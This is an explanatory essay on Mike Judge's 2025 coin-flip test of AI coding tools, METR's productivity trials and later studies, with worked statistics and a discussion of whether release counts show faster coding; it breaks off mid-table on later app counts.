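# Mike Judge's 2025 self-experiment with AI coding tools and his argument from software releases

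## What did Mike Judge test, and what did he find?

In the summer of 2025 the software developer Mike Judge spent six weeks letting a coin decide whether he would do each of his coding tasks with AI or by hand. The AI tasks came out slower, by a median of 21%, though he did not have enough data to tell that difference from luck. He reported this on 3 September 2025 in a Substack post, "Where's the Shovelware? Why AI Coding Claims Don't Add Up", and set a larger argument beside it: if AI made programmers much faster, the world should be filling up with new software, and he could find no sign of that. (Shovelware is software that people turn out in bulk with little care for quality.)

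AI coding tools run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which can write code as well as prose. Some suggest the next few lines while a programmer types. Others, called coding agents, plan a change, write it, run it and correct it over many steps.

Judge is a principal developer at the software consultancy Substantial. In *Where's the Shovelware?*, Judge (2025) describes himself as an early adopter of AI coding tools who had been a fan until about two months before he wrote. He had recently told someone that AI was making him about 25% faster, and he was disappointed that the number wasn't higher. A week later he read a study that made him doubt that estimate altogether.

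### The METR trial

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. In July 2025 it published a trial of AI coding tools on real work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) explain why they thought the trial was needed. Earlier experiments had generally found that AI helps, but many used artificial tasks. In one, developers with AI were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the models' training data. Other studies counted lines of code or batches of submitted changes. AI can increase those counts without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code.

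METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use generative AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited.

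The coin flip provides randomization, meaning that chance alone decides which tasks are done with AI and which without. A developer with a free choice would probably use AI for the tasks that suit it, and a comparison would then measure his choices as much as the tool. Over many tasks, random assignment spreads the easy and hard ones fairly evenly across both groups.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI* found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. That is a time ratio (time with AI divided by time without it) of 1.19, and a ratio below 1 would mean that AI saved time. The confidence interval, which is the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at a stated level (usually 95%), runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown could have been trivial or about twice the estimate. The result is narrowly statistically significant because the interval just excludes zero.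 If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time.

Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a job that takes an hour by hand, they expected to need about 46 minutes with AI and later believed they had needed 48, but the measured average was 71. Outside experts predicted even larger reductions, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

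These findings cover AI tools from February to June 2025, used by people who knew their code very well. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond those conditions. They found evidence that the developers' familiarity with the projects, and the projects' size and age, contributed to the slowdown. They consider their results compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 but later judged the data an unreliable signal (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026).

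### Six weeks of coin flips

The developers' mistake about their own speed seems to have bothered Judge at least as much as the slowdown, because his own estimate could be just as wrong. His 25% was close to their 20%. If his figure is read as a rate of work, the two are equivalent, since someone working at 1.25 times the speed needs 20% less time.

Judge simplified METR's method so that one person could run it. Before starting a task, he estimated how long it would take him to code by hand. He then flipped a coin, using AI if it landed heads and doing the work himself if it landed tails. He recorded his start and finish times to compare the actual time with the estimate, and charted the AI tasks against the others.

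Suppose Judge estimates that a task will take 60 minutes, the coin lands heads, and the work takes 75. That 25% overrun means very little by itself, because programmers misjudge tasks all the time. But Judge should misjudge them in much the same way whichever side the coin lands on. If he is usually too optimistic, both groups of tasks will overrun, so the test is whether the AI group overruns more.

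This only works if Judge estimates each task before flipping the coin. Had he flipped first, he would have known which tasks he would do with AI, and his opinion of AI could have affected his estimates. Someone who believes that AI saves him a fifth of his time may underestimate those tasks without noticing, and they would then look slow only because the estimates were too low.

An estimate made before the coin flip also helps to correct for an unlucky draw. In METR's trial, the raw gap was 34%. Judging by the forecasts developers made before the flip, though, the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and the gap shrank to 19% once Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Chance had inflated the gap by that much even with 246 tasks, and a smaller trial is more exposed to it.

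Judge had to use AI whenever his coin came up heads. METR's developers could leave it off when they thought it useless, and they did so in about a sixth of the AI-allowed tasks with labelled screen recordings. Judge's experiment therefore compares using AI with not using it, while METR's compares being allowed to use it with not being allowed to. Judge's stricter rule would probably make the tools look somewhat worse. METR could also check what people did against screen recordings, whereas Judge relied on his own notes.

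### A slowdown he could not confirm

After six weeks, the tasks Judge did with AI were slower by a median of 21%. The median is the middle value when the results are put in order, so one unusually slow task has little effect on it. Judge does not show how he calculated the figure. It most likely means that the typical AI task took about a fifth longer, relative to his estimate, than the typical task done by hand.

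Judge called this "exactly in line with the METR study", but he conceded that his sample was limited and that the result could be chance. The difference was not statistically significant "at any meaningful level". He estimated that he would need another four months of data to tell whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down.

That last admission deserves more weight than the 21%. Judge measured an apparent slowdown of about a fifth, but the data were noisy enough that no effect, or a modest gain, remained possible. His result is therefore only weak confirmation of METR's 19%, since a somewhat different run of coin flips might have shown a speedup. One link blog's entry on *Where's the Shovelware?* introduced the post as a finding of "absolutely 0 noticeable impact", which is an understandable mistake, but a lack of statistical significance doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

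Judge did firmly conclude that AI was not giving him a massive increase in speed, such as a doubling, because an effect that large would have been statistically significant and he could have stopped there. How well the data support this depends on how many tasks he did and how much their times varied, but he gives neither figure in the paragraphs describing his procedure and result. Those paragraphs also omit the AI tool and model, the kind of tasks, and either a confidence interval for the 21% figure or the raw times needed to calculate one.

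Another developer ran a similar experiment and reported it in more detail than Judge did. *Agentic coding*, whose subtitle reports no effect on the writer's development speed, covers 52 tasks between October 2025 and March 2026. It names the tool, a coding agent called Duende running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and says that working by hand could still include asking a language model a few simple questions. Like Judge, the developer estimated how long each task would take by hand before the flip.

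### Why AI felt faster than it was

If METR's measurements are right, its developers spent many hours with these tools and were still wrong about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down. Judge's explanation is that people remember a tool's occasional spectacular successes more than the time they spent coaxing it on other days. He could weigh those successes against a failure of his own, an attempt to use AI for a task involving Azure Functions, Microsoft's service for running small pieces of code in the cloud.

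Notes from METR's participants describe both kinds of episode. One developer, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw away all the changes and did it by hand. On Judge's account, developers remember the first kind of episode better. METR did not test anybody's memory, so this is a plausible guess. Selective memory of the trial itself can't fully explain the developers' optimism, because they were slightly more optimistic before they started than at the end.

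The developers had a decent sense of which tasks would be long and which short, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time they took. Becker and colleagues compared the forecasts with the actual times and found correlations of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The screen recordings suggest where some of the time went. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing the results. They were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and all of them reported having to modify AI-generated code. Judge had wondered whether seeing code appear so quickly had kept him from counting the time he spent reading it. Some of METR's participants also said that working with AI took less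 effort, which they could easily have mistaken for taking less time.

The misjudgement may even have caused part of the slowdown. METR's developers could stop using AI whenever they liked, but they kept using it, which suggests they did not notice that it was slowing them down.

METR hesitated over whether to lead with the finding that AI had slowed these developers down or to emphasize only the gap between what they expected and what happened (METR, 2025). There is a good case that the gap is the more robust result. At the low end of the confidence interval, developers took only 2% longer, but a developer who believed he had saved 20% would still have been badly wrong.

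MIT Technology Review spoke to more than 30 developers, executives, analysts and researchers and found that some other developers who used the tools were losing their early enthusiasm. Slashdot's *Does AI Really Make Coders Faster?* summarized the magazine's article in December 2025.

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up have nonetheless risen. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher than the figure for value. A person can be right about the speed and still overrate the gain. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the time it would once have taken, but the project doesn't much need a dashboard.

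## What can one developer's six-week trial establish?

Judge's coin-flip data can support the claim that AI did not double his speed, which is the conclusion he drew firmly. They are too noisy to show whether AI slowed him down or made no difference. Similarly, a kitchen scale that wobbles by 100 grams can't show whether a letter weighs 20 grams or 50, but it can show that the letter doesn't weigh a kilo.

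Judge's result was not statistically significant, so he cannot claim that AI slowed him down. To claim that AI made no difference, he would need a confidence interval containing only effects too small to matter.

### A worked example

Judge gives no task count in his account of the result, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose he did 30 tasks, 15 with AI and 15 by hand, and we measure each by the logarithm of the ratio of actual to estimated time. On this scale, a task that takes twice as long as expected and one that takes half as long count equally in opposite directions. Suppose also that these logarithms have a standard deviation (a measure of scatter) of 0.6. A job that typically takes an hour would then take between 33 minutes and 1 hour 49 minutes about two-thirds of the time.

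That much scatter is realistic, since working backwards from the confidence interval of METR's 2025 trial gives a figure of about 0.6 for its tasks. Becker and colleagues found that once they knew how long a developer expected a task to take, knowing the developer's identity added very little. One person's tasks may therefore scatter almost as widely as a whole group's.

The standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance throws off the comparison between the two sets of tasks, is

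0.6 × √(2/15) ≈ 0.22.

Judge's 21% slowdown is a time ratio of 1.21, which has a natural logarithm of 0.19. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.24 to 0.62, which corresponds to time ratios of about 0.79 to 1.86. AI might be reducing the time his tasks take by about a fifth, nearly doubling it, or having an effect anywhere in between.

A ratio of 1, meaning no difference, is well inside this interval. A ratio of 0.8, which matches Judge's belief before he started that AI made him 25% faster, is just barely inside. With 30 tasks, then, his data would not quite have ruled out that belief, which the METR trial had shaken. But a twofold speedup, a ratio of 0.5, is far outside the interval.

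The conclusion about doubling doesn't depend much on the invented numbers. With the same scatter, half a dozen tasks on each side would have been enough to exclude a doubling, and with 15 on each side, the scatter could have been nearly twice as large without changing the conclusion. Judge reported a median, which is noisier than the average used here and would widen the interval by about a quarter on the logarithmic scale, but 0.5 would still be outside it.

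Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. In this example, Judge would have had about an 89% chance of getting a significant result if AI had truly doubled his speed, so his argument that a doubling would have shown up was very nearly right. If AI had truly slowed him by 21%, his chance of detecting it would have been only 14%.

By convention, researchers aim for 80% power. The number of tasks needed on each side is then

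2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6² / (ln 1.21)² ≈ 155,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. At five tasks a week, Judge would need more than a year to complete all 310. The four extra months he thought he needed would bring each side to about 58 tasks and give him roughly a 40% chance of detecting the slowdown. Showing that AI made no difference would be harder still. To pin the effect down to within 5% either way, he would need more than 1,100 tasks on each side.

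Judge writes in *Where's the Shovelware?* that with a massive gain "the study would be over", which suggests that he checked his results as he went and would have stopped once they became significant. This practice raises the chance of a false alarm, from 5% to about 14% for someone who tests the data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result. It did no harm here because Judge never got a significant result, but it would have mattered if he had carried on for four months.

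The closeness of Judge's 21% slowdown to METR's 19% is weak evidence that AI slows him down. In this example, he would see an apparent slowdown of 21% or more about one time in five even if AI made no difference to him. If AI slows him by 19%, a 21% result is only about 1.5 times as likely as if AI has no effect, about six times as likely as if AI makes him 25% faster, and thousands of times as likely as if AI doubles his speed. His result is therefore strong evidence against a doubling, some evidence against the 25% speedup he used to believe in, and almost no evidence against AI having no effect. Another six weeks of coin flips could easily have moved his estimate by 20 points.

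The same arithmetic applies to the other developer's experiment, which covered 52 tasks and reported no effect on development speed. If coin flips had divided the tasks evenly and their times varied as much as METR's, an estimate of no difference would have an interval from about 28% less time to 39% more. A developer who worked a quarter faster with AI could easily get that result. "No effect" is therefore too strong a conclusion, although a doubling of speed again looks very unlikely.

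### What the coin flip protects against

Random assignment makes Judge's trial much fairer than a diary of when AI seemed to help, though a small trial can still be noisy. Bad estimates add noise, so he needs more tasks, but they do not bias the result for or against AI.

Judge's procedure was better than METR's in one respect, because he flipped the coin just before starting each task and so had little chance to arrange his day around the result. METR assigned tasks in batches, and its developers then chose the order. Becker and colleagues point out that a developer might do the tasks without AI first, while he had more energy, and leave the AI tasks for later. They heard no reports of this but could not rule it out.

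Judge could still abandon a task that was going badly. METR's developers intentionally dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they were too hard, and the researchers checked that the reasons were unrelated to whether AI was allowed. Nobody checked this for Judge. If he gave up on hard tasks more often when working by hand, the tasks he finished by hand would be easier, and AI would look worse than it was.

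Judge also knew when he was using AI, whereas patients in a drug trial often don't know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill. He began the trial after METR's result had given him serious doubts about the tools, so he might have given up on a bad AI answer sooner than a believer would, or made a special effort when working by hand. The bias could also have favored AI, since he had been a fan and was disappointed by what he found. Assigning tasks by coin flip doesn't remove this kind of bias, and four more months of tasks would only make the biased estimate more precise.

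Judge timed himself, which was probably not a serious weakness. On the METR tasks that had usable recordings, the researchers estimated a 24% slowdown from the times developers reported and 25% from the length of the recordings.

It is harder to decide which time to count. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing a coding agent, leaves it running for 40 minutes and spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task takes 65 minutes from start to finish but only 25 minutes of his attention. The 65-minute figure overstates the time he lost if he did something useful while the agent ran, but not if he read the news. In METR's first trial, waiting took up only about 4% of developers' time on tasks where AI was allowed, and one developer spent that time on Twitter. Some developers may have lost more time than others. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*,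 a participant describes discovering that Cursor could ring a bell when it had finished, and expects to "reclaim a lot of the AI gains" that way.

The same participant lost time repeatedly correcting the same small violations of his project's conventions in AI-written code. He could have avoided many of them by saving instructions for the model, but had been too lazy to write them. Judge's result likewise depends on both what the tools could do and how well he used them, and a trial with one person cannot separate the two.

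METR's trial shows the risk of generalizing from one experienced user. More practice with Cursor did not seem to help developers during their first 50 hours. Only one developer appeared to have had more than 50 hours, and he was faster with AI, which suggested that practice might eventually help. After the paper came out, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Adding his tasks moved the estimate for experienced users from a speedup of roughly 25% to roughly zero.

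Judge's results also depend on when he considered a task finished. Developers sometimes do extra work when AI makes it easier. METR's developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, though that difference could be chance, and some said that having AI led them to make improvements they would otherwise have skipped. If Judge added more tests or did more tidying on his AI tasks, he would have recorded the extra time but not the improvement in the code. If he accepted worse code, he would have recorded a time saving, but might have had to spend more time on the code later.

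Finally, the choice of tasks affects what Judge's figure measures. In a May 2026 note on how people change their work in response to AI, METR (2026) distinguishes between speedup on the tasks people did before they had AI and speedup on the tasks they do now. Speedup on the old tasks understates how much more valuable people's work has become, because it leaves out the benefit of shifting towards jobs that AI has made quicker. Speedup on the current tasks overstates it, because they include jobs that people would never have attempted by hand. Judge had to be willing to do every task himself if the coin came up tails, which probably kept out large jobs that only make sense with AI. His figure is therefore probably closer to the speedup on old tasks.

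### Larger trials with later tools

METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools and ran into a problem that would now affect anyone repeating Judge's experiment. In the second experiment, ten of the original 16 developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Open-source developers were increasingly using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

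METR (2026) published the raw results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero difference. For the returning developers, chance alone would not readily explain the change from 19% more time to 18% less, but only ten of them came back, and they may not be typical of the original group.

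These negative numbers mean that AI saved time. METR divides the average time with AI by the average time without it and subtracts one. The two ratios are 0.82 and 0.96. But METR calls the first result "a speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown. A reader who took it that way would think that METR had almost exactly repeated its earlier finding. *Vibe Coding (2026)*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, seems to have made this mistake, since it describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged".

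Others have overstated the result in the opposite direction. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post from April, objects to claims that the follow-up showed an 18% productivity boost. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

METR worried mainly about who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers now said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. The first trial had paid $150, and METR thinks the pay cut probably made the problem worse. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said in a survey that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

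An invented example shows how this can hide a speedup. A developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would cut six of them to 57 minutes and the other four to 18 minutes, reducing his total time by 31%. If he leaves those four out of the experiment because he can't bear to do them by hand, the results will show a saving of only 5%.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If developers tend to leave the longest tasks unfinished, the average time without AI is too short, which again makes AI look less useful than it was. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. It adds that the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

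I find this argument persuasive about direction, but it doesn't establish size. Holding back the tasks on which people expect AI to help most hides a speedup only if they are at least roughly right about which tasks those are. METR's first trial gives us reason to question that, because its developers misjudged AI's overall effect. They could still have been right that AI helped more on some tasks than on others, and it would be hard to merely imagine a difference between two hours and 20. But a developer's refusal to work without AI is evidence of what he believes about its effect, which developers in the first trial got wrong.

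The same weakness is more serious in an experiment like Judge's, because nobody pays a self-experimenter to follow the coin flip and nobody notices if he flips again. In summer 2025 Judge doubted the tools enough to give them up for half his tasks. One participant in METR's first trial had already said he was unlikely to join another because he feared losing AI on half his work, and a developer in the second compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. As more developers feel like that, those still willing to give up AI on randomly chosen tasks will increasingly be the sceptics.

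Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task, so that participants cannot hold back tasks they dread. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared software engineers solving a task in an unfamiliar software library with and without AI. Scientific American reports that those with AI were slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. As with Judge's trial, this result leaves open whether AI helped a little or not at all. A set task also may not resemble the work that people normally do.

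METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which no participant had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. Those using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour performance of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because METR counted only active human time, it also did not have to decide how to treat the minutes when an agent was working alone.

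The pilot's figure of 1.8 compares one AI model with another, so it cannot be compared with Judge's 21% or METR's 18%, which compare working with AI to working without it. To produce a comparable figure from the pilot, researchers would have to measure how much faster people are with Opus 4.6 than by hand, and find participants willing to do the task by hand.

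## Does faster coding have to show up as more software?

Judge's second argument, from software releases, doesn't depend on his coin-flip experiment. If AI had made developers much faster, he reasoned, people would be seeing "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the online shop for computer games. He charted new releases, found lines that were "flat at best", and concluded in *Where's the Shovelware?* that "Nobody is shipping more than before."

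The argument runs as follows:

1. Many developers use AI coding tools.
2. They claim that the tools make them much faster, sometimes ten times faster.
3. If so many developers were that much faster, far more new software would come out.
4. The amount of new software coming out is flat.
5. So the claims are false.

Releases could be flat because developers are not much faster with AI tools, because only a few of them are, or because faster coding does not lead to many more releases. Release counts alone can't establish which is true. Judge chose the first explanation. Most of his critics chose one of the others, and some disputed the charts.

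### The charts and Judge's defense of them

Judge charted new mobile apps, new Steam games, domain name registrations, and new public repositories on GitHub, the site where many developers store and share code. Each repository holds the files of one project. Using several series was sensible because, for example, Steam's $100 listing fee might put off some hobbyists but wouldn't stop anyone registering a domain name.

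Judge anticipated several objections. One was that domain names no longer matter, because new sites can use free addresses on hosting services such as Vercel. He answered, "People love their ego domains." To those who blamed developers for writing bad prompts, he cited GitHub's figures for its own assistant, Copilot. New users accepted 29% of its suggestions, and users with six months' experience accepted 34%, which he considered very little improvement. But acceptance is a poor measure of skill, since a skilled user may well reject more suggestions. Judge also thought that code quality had fallen badly and that hardly anyone tested any more, so he probably didn't believe that developers were using the time they saved to make better software.

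*Why aren't you using AI to get rich?*, a post by the blogger marco, quotes Judge's answer to people who call the tools a work in progress. Judge wrote that developers had had the tools for years "and they still suck", while companies were making decisions that affected people's lives as if the tools already worked. He complained that executives were using supposed gains to justify layoffs and low salaries. He told developers under pressure to adopt AI that "You're not falling behind by sticking with what you know works" and advised them to trust their gut if the tools felt clunky or slow.

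The app charts were the weakest part of his evidence. In December 2025 a commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, checked them for a follow-up post and found that they were stock images from the statistics company Statista, with the underlying numbers behind a paywall. The Android chart peaked at 140,000 new apps a month, much more than any other figure the commenter could find. Data from Appfigures, which tracks app stores, showed monthly releases rising by roughly 75% on both major stores starting around March 2025, from about 20,000 to 35,000 on Google's and from 17,000 to 30,000 on Apple's. The commenter thought Judge's GitHub numbers looked correct and agreed that new public repositories were flat.

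One forum comment is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how much of the rise had happened by September, when Judge published. If the comment is right, though, his premise that releases were flat was already failing for mobile apps.

### Was it too early to look?

Five days after Judge's post, the programmer Justin Searls (2025) objected in *I've got your shovelware right here* that much of the data stopped around March or April 2025, exactly when, in his view, AI coding tools became worth using. GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022 as an autocomplete tool, and coding agents began to spread only in early 2025. For most of the period Judge charted, then, using AI meant using autocomplete or a chatbot. Judge's reply that developers had had "these tools" for years treats those earlier tools and agents as the same thing. A developer who started an app with an agent in April would also need time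 to finish it.

Searls doubted that many developers were using agents even by September. A manager had told him about a team that could spend as much as it liked on Anthropic's models, but no developer on it used the account in August. He suspected that vendors' statistics made AI use look more serious than it was. Vendors count a suggestion as accepted when a developer presses Tab without reading it, even if he then deletes most of it.

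Low adoption can hide a large effect. If one developer in ten doubled his output and the rest carried on as before, total releases would rise by 10%, which is easy to miss in a series that goes up and down anyway.

Searls's other objection is less convincing. He argues that one project finished faster than its developer could have managed without AI is enough to show that AI works, and he offers one of his own. It took about a day to build and another to tidy up, with perhaps three hours of his attention, and he thinks it would have taken weeks by hand. At most, this shows that AI sometimes helps, but Judge was asking about developers in general. The "weeks" are also Searls's own estimate, and METR's participants were bad at estimating how AI affected their speed. Searls adds that he wouldn't have bothered to build the project without AI. If anything, this supports Judge's premise that faster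 coding should produce more software, because such projects would add to the release counts if people published them.

The timing objection has held up better. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is driving a boom in modestly successful software projects*, estimates that the amount of new software later increased between twofold and twentyfold, depending on where one looks.

### Software that the charts leave out

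Many programmers who responded to Judge pointed out that their AI-written software never left their own computers or offices. They had built dashboards, tools for moving a customer's data between systems, and scripts they used once and threw away. One described a flight school that now handles its rentals with a small web program instead of paper receipts and a spreadsheet. None of this software appears in an app store. If a company builds a tool to replace one it used to rent, the market for published software may even shrink.

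The charts also don't count new features in existing products. A company that adds twice as many features to its accounting software this year as it did last year still has one accounting app in the store.

These gaps are real, but they can't easily reconcile the largest claims about faster coding with the release data. If AI had multiplied the amount of private software several times over, some of the extra would probably have reached the public, unless people used AI almost exclusively for things they never meant to release.

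### Coding is only part of the work

Suppose that coding is 30% of the work behind a release, and that design, testing, review and everything else make up the other 70%. Doubling the coding speed halves the 30% to 15%, so output rises by a factor of

1/(0.7 + 0.15) ≈ 1.18.

Making coding ten times as fast gives an overall speedup of 1.37 times. Even if code appeared instantly, the speedup would be only 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times. A developer who really does write code ten times as fast could therefore release only about a third more software.

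In a comment that marco reproduces, a programmer describes a manager who expected AI to turn ten days' work into one. The manager had also asked whether the programmer could compile a piece of security software for an old operating system. It took four hours of meetings, which faster coding would not have shortened, to find out that they needed to update a different component on a newer system.

The effect on output depends heavily on coding's share of the work. Judge picked a good example, because someone churning out Tetris clones can skip most of the design, review and testing. If coding is 80% of the job, doubling its speed raises output by about 67%. The bottleneck objection is therefore much weaker for shovelware than for something like a bank's payment system.

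For company software, however, the factor of 1.18 may be too high, because it assumes that developers spend the time they save on coding on the remaining work, which other people often do. If a team writes ten changes a week and its reviewers can handle eleven, doubling the team's coding speed adds one finished change a week, and the rest of the extra code waits for review.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested how much of a coding speedup reaches the final product. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on more than 100,000 developers, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. They then followed the work from lines of code to commits (saved batches of changes), pull requests (changes submitted for review) and finally releases. These are the estimated increases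 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Repositories worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents that a developer supervises as they work | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |

Adding agents that work unsupervised brings the cumulative gain in commits to 180%, but the gain in releases is still only 30%.

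Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for the effort of checking and assembling it. In their model, if human effort stays fixed at a stage where 1% more code would raise output by 0.5%, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

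Developers may adopt new tools when they are busiest, which would inflate all these estimates. As a check, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Docker, a packaging tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That is much smaller than the 109% rise for supervised agents, but a bias of similar size could account for much of the 20% gain in releases.

If the autocomplete estimate is right, though, the early tools helped a little, which largely explains Judge's charts. If half of all developers had adopted autocomplete and each had then made 10% more releases, total releases would have grown by 5% over almost three years, too little to notice in a chart.

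### What happened inside companies

Public release counts are a poor measure of the software that companies write for themselves or for existing customers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied that work directly, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar meetings and entries in Jira, a task-management program.

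Because the firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare each firm's change after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that had not adopted it yet or never did. This design, a staggered difference-in-differences, relies on the assumption that the firms would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that firms differ in how long they take over security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, for reasons plausibly unrelated to how fast they are growing.

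After firms adopted coding agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and made 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. With the simpler assistants, lines of code rose 12%, commits 9% and pull requests 5%, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. These are averages for whole firms, including developers who ignored the tools, so the effect on those who used them was probably larger.

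Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues, which teams close once the code is in use, and resolved "epics", which are whole projects or features. Both counts rose slightly after adoption, but the increases were not statistically significant. For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Developers might have been working on larger issues, which a count would miss, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no sign that issues had become larger.

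This largely answers the objection that AI's benefits went into new features for existing products, because the epics count those features. But it does not show that AI added nothing. If coding is 30% of the work and developers write code 30% faster, output should rise by about 7%, which is well below the 12% limit.

Companies could also have used their gains to cut staff instead of producing more software. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, and for agents they rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and doesn't rule out a cut of a tenth.

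Chen and Stratton identify the bottleneck for agents as code review, in which colleagues check a change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Faros AI, another company that analyzes engineering data, found a similar pattern in 2025 among more than 10,000 developers. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their reviews took 91% longer. Those teams may differ from others in other ways, so Chen and Stratton's comparison over time is better evidence that AI caused the delays.

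Companies could try to remove this bottleneck by having AI review the code too, and a few already build software with little or no human involvement. So far the benefits are uncertain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a survey at a large multinational company in which developers who used AI for reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up with them.

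### Which claims flat releases can refute

Judge's argument works best against the claim that AI has made most developers ten times as productive. If even half of them had reached that level, total output would be five and a half times as high. Bottlenecks are no defence of this claim, because a developer who is ten times as productive overall has already overcome them. The weaker claim that most developers write code ten times as fast is harder to dismiss for company software, but the argument still counts against it for shovelware. If coding is 80% of the work, a tenfold coding speedup for half of developers would more than double the number of shovelware releases.

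Modest gains are easily consistent with Judge's flat release charts. If half of all developers wrote code 25% faster, as Judge once thought he did, and coding was 30% of their work, releases would rise by about 3%. Very uneven gains are also consistent with the charts, since making one developer in a hundred ten times as productive would add only 9% to the total. The claim that "nobody is shipping more than before" is therefore too strong, even if every chart was accurate.

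His advice has the same limit. Flat release totals through spring 2025 gave a developer fair reason to doubt that everyone else was getting much faster. But she could not infer from them whether the tools were slowing her down, or whether she could safely ignore the agents that were just coming out.

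## Did the missing software appear later?

Much of the missing software did appear later. In February 2026, five months after Judge's post, the Financial Times re-examined three of his measures: code uploaded to GitHub, new iPhone apps and new website registrations. All three had turned clearly upward by the end of 2025. The newspaper noted that the change coincided with the launch of coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (quoted in Carrigan, 2026, *The productivity gains of agentic AI are starting to show*).

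Another early sign came from Hacker News, where members announce things they have made in posts labelled "Show HN". Pete Goldsmith found that the monthly number of these posts had more than doubled in a year. Their share of all story submissions had also risen sharply, so the site's growth can't explain the increase. In *The shovelware cometh*, Santo (2026) took this as the start of the flood that Judge had asked about. But Hacker News attracts people who try new tools early, so the doubling may not hold for software in general.

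Judge had described the lines on his charts as "flat at best", and later counts exist for each kind of software he charted. For iPhone apps, *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (Ariel, 2025) reports estimates from the research firm Appfigures, and The Information reports estimates from its rival Sensor Tower. Pootlepress, a blog by an employee of the company behind WordPress.com, cites domain figures from the registry operator Verisign. *Is building games faster really better?* (2026), a post on a game developers' forum, takes its Steam counts from the tracking site SteamDB.

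| Series | Later counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New iPhone apps | 557,000 in 2025, up 24% | Ariel, December 2025 |
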